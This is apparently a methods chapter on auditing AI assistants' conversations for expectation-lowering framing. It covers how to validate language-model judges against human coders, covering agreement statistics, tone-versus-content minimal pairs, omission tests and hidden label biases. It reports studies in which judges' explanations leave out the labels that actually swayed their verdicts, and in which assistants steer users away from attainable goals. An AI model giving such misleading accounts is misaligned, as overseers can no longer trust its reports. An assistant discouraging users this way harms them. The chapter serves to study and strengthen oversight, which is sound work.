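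A cascade like this suits a benchmark, which needs clear test cases but doesn't need to include every violation. The 1,047 cases left at the end can't be used to estimate how common violations are in WildChat, because the weakest model filters first and nobody knows how many violations it removed.

Claude-Opus-4.6 also did several jobs. It applied the last filter, determined which rules each message could trigger, approved the rewritten messages, and judged the final replies. Any kind of violation it misses is therefore unlikely to enter the benchmark, and would not be counted if it did. An audit that used its judge to pick its test cases would have the same weakness.

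Huang and colleagues compared the judge with people on 90 replies. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the human annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. In a second study, with 20 replies for each of the nine rules, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. On flattery, the judge's kappa was only 0.44, against 0.76 between people. To spot flattery, a reader has to decide whether praise goes beyond what the user's message warrants. Spotting expectation-lowering framing requires a similar comparison with the facts, so the judge may also agree less with people there. Both studies used replies to messages already in the benchmark, so neither could reveal violations that the cascade had discarded.

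The researchers tried two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and the ranking of the 26 models hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation was at least 0.96, where 1 means the rankings are identical. But GPT-5.4 agreed much less with the human annotators in the second study, with a kappa of 0.44. Evidently a judge can rank models in nearly the same order as a better judge while getting many individual labels wrong.

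A ranking of models stays the same as long as the judge's errors affect all of them in roughly the same way. If one judge gives three models violation rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and another gives them 20%, 40% and 60%, the rank correlation is 1. An auditor can use a stable ranking to find out which assistant lowers expectations most, but not how often any of them does it. Rankings are also more likely to be stable when the models are far apart, as they were here, with violation rates from 13.8% to 67.3%. Two successive versions of one assistant might be close enough for the judge's errors to reverse their order.

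### Settings to fix before the scan

The auditor has to decide how much of each conversation the judge and the screener read. The main results in *EUDAIMONIA* cover only the reply to a user's opening message. When Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, the ranking largely carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 15 models they had tested both ways. But a few models moved a long way, including Claude-Opus-4.7, which fell from fifth to 11th, and Claude-Opus-4.6, which fell from sixth to 14th. All 15 models also broke at least one rule in a larger share of the longer conversations than of the opening messages, partly because they had several replies in which to break one. An auditor who counts conversations should therefore have the judge and the screener read each one in full, as the human coders do.

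Even that leaves out what the user said in other conversations, which Sharma and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. An assistant with memory across conversations might have the machine repairer's marks from an earlier chat that the judge wasn't given. The auditor should give the judge everything the assistant had access to, or at least record when this isn't possible.

If the judge rates severity, the auditor needs a cutoff for what counts as a flag, and that choice can change the reported rate severalfold. In the Claude.ai study, the clusters of moderate or severe reality distortion potential cover 7,200 conversations, or 0.48% of the sample, more than six times the share rated severe. Under that scale's instructions, leaving something out is generally less serious than actively confirming a false belief. An auditor who copied that rule and counted only moderate and severe ratings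 would probably miss most single omissions, including the reply about the rent. It is safer to choose the cutoff using human-labelled conversations before looking at the scan's results, and to save every rating so that others can try a different cutoff.

The usual reason to use a screener is to save money. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. A strong judge reading every conversation in full would probably cost far more. At invented prices of 0.1 cents per conversation for the screener and 2 cents for the judge, judging all million conversations would cost $20,000. Adding the screener from the running example would reduce the total to about $5,300, a saving of $14,700, but the scan would miss 1,920 true cases that the judge would have flagged.

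For roughly the same money, the judge could instead read 250,000 conversations chosen at random, with no screener. It would flag about 4,000 of the 5,000 true cases among them, far fewer than the 14,080 flagged with the screener. The screener is therefore better for an auditor who wants as many examples as possible. But the random sample is better for an auditor who only wants to estimate a rate, because the estimate doesn't depend on the unknown number of cases the screener misses.

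Finally, the auditor should keep the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings fixed for the whole scan. Sharma and colleagues similarly applied the same prompts and classification system to about 564,000 feedback conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They couldn't say whether the cause was new models, different users or users' growing willingness to confide. If they had rated each month's conversations at the time with the newest model, a change of judge would have been another possible cause.

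Small departures from a frozen setup are hard to avoid, so the auditor should log them. When Huang and colleagues added four new models in September 2026, their software couldn't parse the judge's output for 674 of 12,588 checks, so they repeated those checks with a different prompt. Because they reported this, readers know that about 5% of the labels for those models came from the second prompt.

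Freezing the judge also keeps the auditor from using better models as they appear. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to strengthen its privacy protections, and a provider may withdraw an old model. Before switching, the auditor can run the old and new judges on the same conversations, including the human-labelled ones. If the new judge flags 8% of them and the old one flagged 6.5%, a similar jump in the next scan may be due entirely to the change of judge rather than a change in the assistant.

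## Measuring agreement with human coders

Once the judge's model, prompt and settings are fixed, the auditor can check how often its labels match those of people who read the same conversations. The comparison has four steps:

1. Two or more coders label each conversation independently from the codebook, without seeing the judge's label.
2. The auditor measures how well the coders agree with each other.
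3. The auditor compares the judge with the coders on conversations that nobody used while writing the codebook or the prompt.
4. The auditor reports every figure with a confidence interval, both overall and for each of the five forms of the framing.

The team should measure agreement between human coders first because it shows whether people can apply the definition consistently. If they can't, there is no stable standard for the judge to match, and the team should revise the codebook before paying for the remaining work.

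Coders work blind because a confident explanation from the judge could sway them. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) had 30 annotators rate each conversation before learning how it was built. In some of the conversations, a simulated assistant had been made to depart from its procedure at a known turn. The researchers then told the annotators which faulty instruction the assistant had supposedly received. Annotators confirmed the real instruction in 91% of the altered conversations and accepted a false one in 8% of the unaltered ones.

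An auditor could use the same method when coders review disputed cases. Once the coders have submitted their blind labels, the auditor would show them the judge's explanations, mixed with invented explanations for replies that every coder had labeled harmless. If the coders accept many of the invented explanations, any labels they change after reading the real ones are weak evidence that the judge was right.

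Confidence intervals will be wide for the rarer forms of the framing. If coders find 20 omissions and the judge flags 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. If it flagged 80 of 100, the interval would be 71% to 87%. If a fifth of the true cases in the running example are omissions, coders would have to read about 5,000 random conversations to find 20. The auditor will probably need to add conversations that are more likely to contain the framing, which changes the agreement figures.

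### What kappa and AC1 measure

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two labellers with the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of conversations that the two labellers label the same way. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is the share they would match on if each kept their own overall flag rate but assigned the flags at random.

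Suppose the coders' labels are correct and half of the sample consists of true cases. The judge in the running example flags 80% of the true cases and 5% of the others, which is 42.5% of the sample, and it agrees with the coders on 87.5%. The chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.425 + 0.5 \times 0.575 = 0.5$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.875 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.75$$

At 2% prevalence, the judge flags 6.5% of conversations and agrees with the coders on 94.7%. Chance agreement is now $0.02 \times 0.065 + 0.98 \times 0.935 = 0.9176$, so kappa falls to 0.36. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both samples, so the drop in kappa is due only to the change in prevalence.

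Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is $p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two labellers' flag rates. This estimate approaches zero as flags become rare, whereas kappa's approaches one.

| | Judge, half true cases | Judge, 2% true cases | Judge that never flags, 2% true cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observed agreement | 87.5% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
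| Chance agreement, kappa | 50.0% | 91.8% | 98.0% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 49.7% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| AC1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

AC1 addresses a problem with kappa, which can be low for a rare label even when two labellers hardly ever differ. But the judge that never flags anything scores higher on AC1 than the one that finds most of the cases. An auditor should therefore report both coefficients, along with the confusion table, which counts each combination of human and judge labels. A reader can work out the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those counts. If the auditor used the judge's flags to choose the sample, the auditor first needs to reweight the counts to match the full set of conversations.

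In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) reported both coefficients for this reason. They had 11 language models and three people classify questions students asked chatbots. On the questions the people labelled, the people's agreement with each other was 0.47 by Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers) and 0.56 by AC1, while the models' agreement with each other was 0.53 and 0.60. Because the two coefficients followed similar trends, the researchers concluded that uneven categories had not distorted kappa. They also cautioned that people's lower consistency doesn't make their labels less correct than the models'.

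### Recent results on labels that need interpretation

Three studies from 2026 are useful comparisons because each used a language-model judge to assign labels that depend on interpretation and also measured how well people agreed.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models respond when a user disputes an answer. Their judge labelled, among other things, whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used a judge to sort users' messages into collaborative ones, which build on the chatbot's last reply, and directive ones, which only give an order. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a judge to decide whether a chatbot had completed the user's task.

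| Label | Source | Kappa, judge and human | Kappa, human and human |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit apology | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Who holds authority | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Claim outcome | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Collaborative or directive | Morabito and colleagues | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.40 by task) | 0.51 |
| Task completion | Hicke and Tomlinson | 0.29 and 0.12 | 0.25 |

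The rows can't be ranked strictly because the studies drew their samples differently. Still, agreement was highest on something stated plainly in the text, an apology, as it was with Moore and colleagues' codes.

For claim outcome, the judge agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Alnasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the difficulty lies mostly in the fine distinctions between outcomes rather than in the judge. Merging the four outcomes into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", raised both kappas to 0.67.

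But another result fits that explanation less well. On responses where both people chose the same one of the four outcomes, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it often went wrong on responses that the people found clear. With the two merged outcomes, it matched them 85.2% of the time. A judge can therefore have the same kappa as a human coder but make different mistakes. The human coders' kappa is also uncertain, since it comes from only 100 responses. By a rough calculation, its 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.67.

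In the task-completion study, the judge agreed with one of the two human coders more than the coders agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the judge is reliable, because the coders' kappa was only 0.25. According to the confusion tables, the coders disagreed about 97 conversations, and in 51 of those one said "not completed" and the other said "completed". Most of the 51 had no concrete task, as when a user only says "Hi". The definition didn't cover such conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson decided to treat the label as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task. A codebook for expectation-lowering framing needs a rule for users who state no goal, or coders may disagree in the same way.

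The same study shows how much the choice of sample affects measured agreement. The researchers drew equal numbers of conversations from each of the judge's three labels. On that sample, one person agreed with the judge 52% of the time and the other 39%. After reweighting to the real frequency of each label, the estimates were 72% and 81%. The order reversed because the second person agreed with nearly all of the judge's "completed" labels, and the judge rarely used the other two labels in the full data.

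In the study of collaborative messages, human coders agreed with each other moderately well, but the judge agreed with them much less. Morabito and colleagues used the judge's labels to compare participants they had told to expect a strong model with those they had told to expect a weak one. They argue that the judge's errors could only have hidden a difference between the groups, because the judge wasn't told which group a message came from.

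That holds only if the judge makes errors equally often in both groups. On the task with the clearest difference, participants who expected a strong model wrote shorter messages. If the judge misclassifies short messages more often, its errors could have created some of the difference. An auditor who compares groups of users should measure the judge's errors separately for each group.

### Dropping the labels that fail

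Researchers can respond to low agreement by leaving the affected labels out of the results. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond when a simulated user who has mentioned suicidal thoughts turns down outside help. A judge applied many labels to every reply, such as whether the chatbot asked what was stopping the user from seeking help. One person coded 100 replies without seeing the judge's codes, and the researchers analysed only labels with a kappa above 0.60. The ten they kept had kappas from 0.68 to 0.88.

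The rule keeps unreliable labels out of the findings, and stating it openly lets readers judge it. But it would cause problems in an audit of expectation-lowering framing. The judge in the running example would pass on a sample in which half the cases are true (kappa 0.75) but fail on a random sample (kappa 0.36). The rule would also tend to remove the forms that are hardest to recognise. If open discouragement passed and omissions failed, the audit would report a lower rate only because it had stopped counting omissions. An auditor who uses a cutoff should name every form it removed.

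Nepal and colleagues note that they couldn't estimate agreement between human coders, since only one person coded the replies. Without that estimate, a kappa below 0.60 might reflect a poor judge, a vague definition or a careless coder, and each needs a different remedy.

Testing the judge only on conversations where the coders agree can overstate how well it matches them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five annotators compared each of thousands of model-written replies with a reply by a professional writer. A judge using a five-point scale chose the annotators' most common score 34% of the time when only two of the five had chosen that score, 38% when three or four had, and 63% when all five had, which happened on only about a quarter of the items.

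If human coders often disagree about a type of conversation, the auditor can expect the judge to be less reliable on it too, and can have people review more of the judge's flags for that type.

### Whether the judge could replace a coder

Researchers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Morabito and colleagues make this argument about a second judge, which scored participants' work. The average rank correlation was 0.30 both between pairs of human raters and between the judge and the raters. But the judge agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other on one task (0.58 against 0.39) and less on the other two. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers compared the judge with the average of three raters. An average is usually easier to match than one person, since averaging removes some of each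 person's quirks.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more formal procedure. With three coders, the auditor sets one aside and checks whether that coder or the judge agrees more closely with the other two, then repeats this for each coder. The judge passes if it does about as well as the people it would replace. The test needs only a modest number of labelled examples. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, models passed only some of the time, and the result also depended on the prompt.

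The original test assumes that the same people label every item, which is hard to arrange when coders need ten minutes for a long conversation. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It works by repeated resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of the available human labels.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those labels with the judge's.
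4. Compare the agreement within the all-human panel with the agreement within the mixed panel.

The judge passes if, across many such samples, the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower than a human-only panel's. About 100 items were often enough for this test. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

For a rare label, both the sample and the measure of agreement matter. A random sample of 100 conversations at 2% prevalence would contain about two true cases. If two coders each find 80% of the true cases and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent, they would give the same label 97.4% of the time. A judge that never flags anything would also match each coder 97.4% of the time, so by raw agreement it would seem as good as a second coder. The auditor could detect this failure by using kappa or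 a sample with many more true cases.

### Conversations with more than one defensible label

Both tests treat disagreement between coders as noise around a correct answer, but some conversations may not have one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) find that when several ratings of the same item are reasonable, the way researchers collect ratings, combine them and measure agreement can change which judge looks best, and even what they conclude about the system under test.

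Suppose three coders label 100 conversations like the novelist's, one of the disputed cases in the codebook examples. All three think either label is defensible, but the form requires one, so each tosses a coin for each conversation. Any two of them will match on about 50 conversations and have a kappa of about 0, even though they hold the same view. If the auditor then treats the majority label as correct, the best possible judge would match it about half the time.

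Coders could instead tick every label they would accept. The auditor can then distinguish a coder who is unsure from one who is certain but disagrees with a colleague, and count the judge as wrong only when it gives a label that the coders reject. But a coder who ticks both labels whenever a case is difficult makes any judge look accurate, so the auditor should report how often coders tick both. The overall rate may also have to be a range, such as 2% to 3% if 2% of conversations clearly contain the framing and another 1% could reasonably be labeled either way.

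### When coders and judge share the same low expectations

All these methods use human labels as the standard. But a coder's judgment of what the facts warrant depends partly on what the coder thinks people can achieve, and some coders may expect less of certain groups and consider that realistic. In the codebook examples, the assistant steered a school leaver with strong grades towards local colleges because of her school. A coder who believes that pupils from such schools struggle at selective universities might see nothing wrong with this advice. A judge's labels might reflect the same assumption and match the coder's.

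In the running example, the judge misses 4,000 of the 20,000 true cases. If the coders would miss the same 4,000, the judge's sensitivity measured against their labels would be 100% instead of 80%. If most of those cases involved users from one group, the audit would also report that the assistant rarely lowers that group's expectations. Adding coders with the same outlook would only make the agreement look more reliable. The finding that judges do best where people agree doesn't solve this problem, since people can agree because a case is clear or because they share a prejudice.

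The auditor can test whether coders apply a double standard. Half of them, chosen at random, read a conversation in which the user attends a struggling state school. The other half read the same conversation, with the same grades, but the user attends a well-known private school. If 40% of 100 coders flag the reply in the first version and 60% of 100 do in the second, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34. The test cannot detect low expectations that coders apply to everyone.

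Coders from the affected group may recognise a limit on expectations that others take for granted, and may know of options that outsiders don't. But a few people can't speak for a whole group, and some of them may have the adaptive preferences Elster described. Transcripts also often don't show which group a user belongs to. It makes sense to keep these coders' labels separate at first, because combining them with a larger panel's by majority vote would hide any disagreement.

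Domain experts can correct factual mistakes. An admissions officer knows whether the university would accept the machine repairer's evening course, which most coders would have to guess. Experts are less reliable at judging a person's chances of success. Past success rates describe the people who applied, often with little support, and a low rate may partly reflect earlier discouragement. An expert may also apply a group's average to a person whose record is much better than average. Experts' most useful contribution is probably a written note on rules, deadlines and entry requirements that every coder can use.

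Users know things about their goals and circumstances that no coder does, but their ratings depend on what they expected. In an experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people worked with a chatbot after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and on their confidence in working with it, not on the measured quality of the work. On the last task, people who had read the understated description were more likely to say that the model had met or exceeded their expectations, although the description made no difference to quality. These expectations concerned software rather than a person's own prospects, but a user who expects little from life could well be pleased with a modest suggestion for a similar reason.

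Auditors would do better to question users after telling them what the assistant left out. The auditor could tell the machine repairer that her marks met the entry requirement and ask whether she would have wanted the assistant to say so. Even then, someone who has already paid for the certificate may prefer to defend her choice, and the users who reply to a survey may not be typical.

Data on users' later behaviour avoid some of these problems because they show what people did. It would be worrying if many users with strong marks stopped planning their applications after replies like this one. But people also give up plans because of money, illness or a change of mind, and an auditor rarely sees what they would have done after a different reply. Following users over months also raises privacy problems. These data would also reflect the effect of a reply, whereas the codebook labels only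 what the reply invites.

For a first audit, the most practical of these remedies are expert notes combined with a separate panel from the affected groups, because both can use existing transcripts. If the two panels still disagree after reading the same facts, the auditor should report the judge's agreement with each. Choosing one panel as the standard would assume that panel's answer to how much these users could reasonably hope for.

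## Testing whether the judge responds to wording or to meaning

A judge can agree well with human coders even if it responds mainly to tone. It may flag a fair answer because of gloomy words, as in "Unfortunately, contesting a rent rise takes months, and realistically it's stressful, but your notice is too short to be valid, so you have a good case." It may also miss a cheerful answer that closes off a goal, such as the one that congratulates the machine repairer and steers her towards a certificate.

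Ordinary agreement figures can hide both errors when tone and content usually go together. Suppose half the replies in a labelled sample lower expectations. Nine in ten of those sound gloomy, and nine in ten of the others sound cheerful. A program that simply flagged every gloomy reply would agree with the coders 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, higher than the 0.75 of the running example's judge on a balanced sample. But it would be wrong about every cheerful reply that lowers expectations and every gloomy reply that doesn't.

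Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, argue that if 80% of the safe responses in a labelled dataset contain an apology, high agreement with the labels can't show whether a judge recognises safety or just apologies. They put an apology in front of a response, changed nothing else, and asked 11 models which version was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original. GPT-4o favoured the apologetic version by 83 points, Command R favoured the original by 49, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In more realistic comparisons, between responses from two different models, adding apologies changed the win rate by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably harder to sway.

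Those judges all date from 2024 or earlier. A table in *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists friendliness, politeness and enthusiasm among the attributes associated with judges' preferences, though friendly answers may simply be better ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models to rate how positive or negative sentences were on a seven-point scale. The models differed from the average human rating by only 0.37 points per sentence. Current judges can evidently measure tone well, but a separate test is needed to show whether they can ignore it when asked about something else.

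### Crossing tone with content

The test uses minimal pairs, which are two messages that differ in one chosen respect and in nothing else. For each situation, the auditor writes four replies, so that both tones appear with both kinds of content. These are for the machine repairer:

| | Lowers expectations | Doesn't lower expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Congratulations on your marks! A degree is a long road alongside a job, so how about a lovely six-month drawing certificate?" | "Congratulations, your marks meet the entry requirement! The part-time degree takes six years alongside a job. Let's start by finding the application deadline." |
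| Blunt | "You have good marks. A degree is long and hard to combine with a job. Do a six-month drawing certificate." | "Your marks meet the entry requirement. Realistically, the part-time degree means six years of study on top of a job. Find the application deadline." |

Suppose the auditor does this for 200 situations and the judge flags the following shares (the figures are invented):

| | Lowers expectations | Doesn't lower expectations | Effect of content |
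|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| Blunt | 95% | 17% | 78 points |
| Effect of tone | 25 points | 15 points | |

The auditor finds the effect of tone by comparing the two rows within a column, where the content is fixed, and the effect of content by comparing the two columns within a row. If tone had no effect, the differences along the bottom would be zero. This judge responds mostly to content, but it misses 30% of the warm replies that lower hopes and flags 17% of the blunt ones that are fair.

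The judge's overall accuracy therefore depends on how the assistant talks. If 60% of the true cases and 80% of the harmless conversations are warm, this judge has the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 used in the running example. If every reply were warm, its sensitivity would be 0.70 and its specificity 0.98. An auditor who measured the judge's error rates on one version of an assistant can't assume that they apply to a friendlier version.

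Because the two replies in a pair share a situation, the auditor should count the pairs in which the label changes. Suppose the judge flags both versions in 2 of the 200 harmless pairs, only the blunt one in 32 and only the warm one in 2. If tone made no difference, the 34 changes would split about evenly, and McNemar's test gives a probability of less than one in a million for a split at least this uneven.

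Some labels will change when the judge is rerun on the same message. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their judges at temperature zero, 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's votes still changed. Running each message several times measures this noise.

Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a 15-point effect but could easily miss a small one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the same test on models making decisions about job, loan and university applications. In the hiring task, with up to 1,336 applications for each attribute, it found effects of about three to five points. An effect that small would still matter in a scan. If the assistant's tone raised the false-flag rate by three points across all 980,000 harmless conversations, the judge would produce 29,400 extra wrong flags, which is more than its total number of correct flags.

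It is hard to change the tone without changing the message. "Realistically" can be a matter of style, but it can also imply that the user's chances are poor. "Don't bother applying" is both blunt and discouraging. Coders who don't know the purpose of the test should label all four versions, and the auditor should discard any set in which their labels don't match the intended design. A language model can write the first drafts, but people need to check them for dropped or added facts.

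### Hedging, length, dialect, translation and quotation

The same method works for other features of wording. In each test below, the label should stay the same.

| Feature | Change | What coders should check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "You can apply this year" becomes "It looks as if you can apply this year" | The reply still presents the option fairly |
| Length | The reply repeats its advice in other words | The addition contains no new fact or option |
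| Dialect | The user's message is in a regional dialect, and the reply is unchanged | The goal and the facts are the same |
| Translation | The whole conversation is in another language | A suggestion hasn't become an instruction, or the reverse |
| Quoted speech | The reply quotes a teacher's remark that "people like you never finish", and rejects it | The reply clearly disagrees with the remark |

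Published results don't settle what to expect from these tests. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content. Padding one summary with redundant text, or making it sound more confident, shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that length had little effect, and that several judges slightly favoured the shorter version. Tapwal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty but people didn't. A judge with that bias might flag an honest "probably" as expectation-lowering.

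The dialect test needs particular care because a judge that fails it would distort comparisons between groups of users. Arcuschin and colleagues found that writing formality and English proficiency affected some models' decisions about applicants. If a judge rates informal writers as less able, it may classify a smaller goal as realistic for them. The audit would then miss lowered expectations for the users who may encounter them most often.

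### Labels that moved the verdict without appearing in the explanation

An auditor might hope to catch these errors by reading the judge's explanations. Two studies that inserted irrelevant labels suggest that this won't work.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After the texts, the prompt included labels stating who had written each one or when. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

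GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. The shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labelling an ELI5 answer "expert" instead of "unknown source" made GPT-4o choose it 18 points more often. The models never mentioned a label in their explanations, and gave reasons such as clarity and completeness. These are net shifts, so more individual verdicts may have changed than the figures show.

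Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The results on the stories, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
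| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping "male" and "female" moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction. Some judges mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on factual questions. Gemma 3 mentioned the education label in 58% of its ELI5 explanations and Qwen3 in 76%.

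But a judge could mention a label that had little or no effect on its verdicts. On ELI5, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved Qwen3's verdicts by only 3 points and Gemma 3's by 0. So explanations don't reliably show what influenced a verdict, since they can also leave out an influence that mattered.

An explanation can also mislead while being factually correct. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Similarly, a judge could flag the blunt reply to the machine repairer for stressing six years of study, but pass the warm reply, which mentions the same six years,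 as "honest about the commitment". Each explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that conversation.

A judge's stated reason is therefore not evidence of what produced the flag. To find that out, the auditor has to change one thing and see whether the flag changes. Explanations still point reviewers to something they can check, such as an option the judge labels as missing.

Both label studies tested verdicts on quality, not on expectation-lowering framing, so a judge that prefers stories by educated authors may still judge the certificate correctly. The prompts also stated the labels outright, which made them unusually prominent. All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and there may be no direct replication on newer judges. The recent models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested were accurate on average, but that study didn't insert hidden labels. An auditor using a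 current model should repeat the experiment with labels that a scan could contain, such as the user's education or the assistant's name.

### When the problem is something missing

Omission needs its own test because no phrase signals a missing option. A judge that has learned to ignore "unfortunately" may still overlook that a reply never mentioned part-time study.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple form of the task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed 14 models the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6%.

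Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines into the poems instead of deleting any, the three models they tested had an F1 of nearly 99.5%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without extended reasoning from 66.9% to 83.3%. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the attention mechanism, which links one piece of text to another, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for an audit because a reply may leave out only one important option.

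The benchmark differs from an audit in ways that make it both harder and easier. Its documents averaged 2,700 tokens (word fragments), which is longer than most replies. But the models had the complete original to compare against, while a judge has to work out what the assistant could have said. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may do much better at finding deleted lines. Fu and colleagues caution that even solving their benchmark wouldn't show that a model can handle subtler omissions.

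The auditor can measure the difference directly with seeded cases. The auditor takes replies that coders have labelled harmless and makes two altered versions of each, one with a discouraging sentence added and one with the sentence that named the ambitious option removed. Coders then confirm that both versions deserve a flag, since a reply can lose a sentence and still be harmless. If the judge flags 45 of 50 additions but only 20 of 50 deletions, its sensitivity is 90% for open discouragement and 40% for omission.

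### Repairs and what they may break

The most promising fix is to have the judge answer factual questions before it gives a verdict. It writes down what goal the user stated, what the reply recommended, and which feasible options the reply left out. The last question works a little like the placeholder in *AbsenceBench*, because a written list of options gives the judge something to check the reply against. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also recommend narrower questions, though they didn't test this approach.

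The kind of question a judge is asked seems to affect how much padding changes its verdicts. When Tapwal and colleagues told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the effect of padding increased, moving verdicts by 9 to 14 points. Fluency is partly a matter of style, so including it may have led judges to reward style. In another method, the judge first wrote notes supported by exact quotes, then scored the texts from those notes alone, without being able to change them. Padding then moved verdicts by at most 2 points. The evidence is thin because it comes from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging summaries, without confidence intervals.

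For an omission, the judge has to quote the user's messages, as in the codebook. A mistake in an early answer can still decide the verdict. For example, if the judge records the machine repairer's goal as "improve her technical skills", the certificate fully serves that goal. Coders should therefore check a sample of the judge's intermediate answers as well as its final flags.

Another fix is to have a second model rewrite the reply in neutral language and show the judge only the rewrite. This removes the warmth, but sometimes the framing is in the wording. "Treat yourself to something manageable" might become "consider a shorter course", which no longer implies that the degree is beyond her. The rewriting model might also change "you might get in" to "you can get in", or add an option that the original reply left out. It is safer to have the judge label both versions and to have human reviewers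 check the conversations where the labels conflict.

The auditor can also add hard pairs to the judge's prompt, such as a warm reply that lowers hopes beside a blunt one that doesn't. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that this could make the judge stricter. In their experiment, judges marked answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. With a long prompt containing detailed instructions and many examples, that share fell to 52.4%. Accuracy barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the longer instructions.

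A stricter judge can produce many false flags when true cases are rare. If the hard pairs reduced the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93, it would wrongly flag 19,600 more conversations. The judge might also overfit to details of the examples and flag any reply that mentions a certificate. The auditor should therefore test it on pairs about subjects that don't appear in the prompt.

### Training an assistant against the judge

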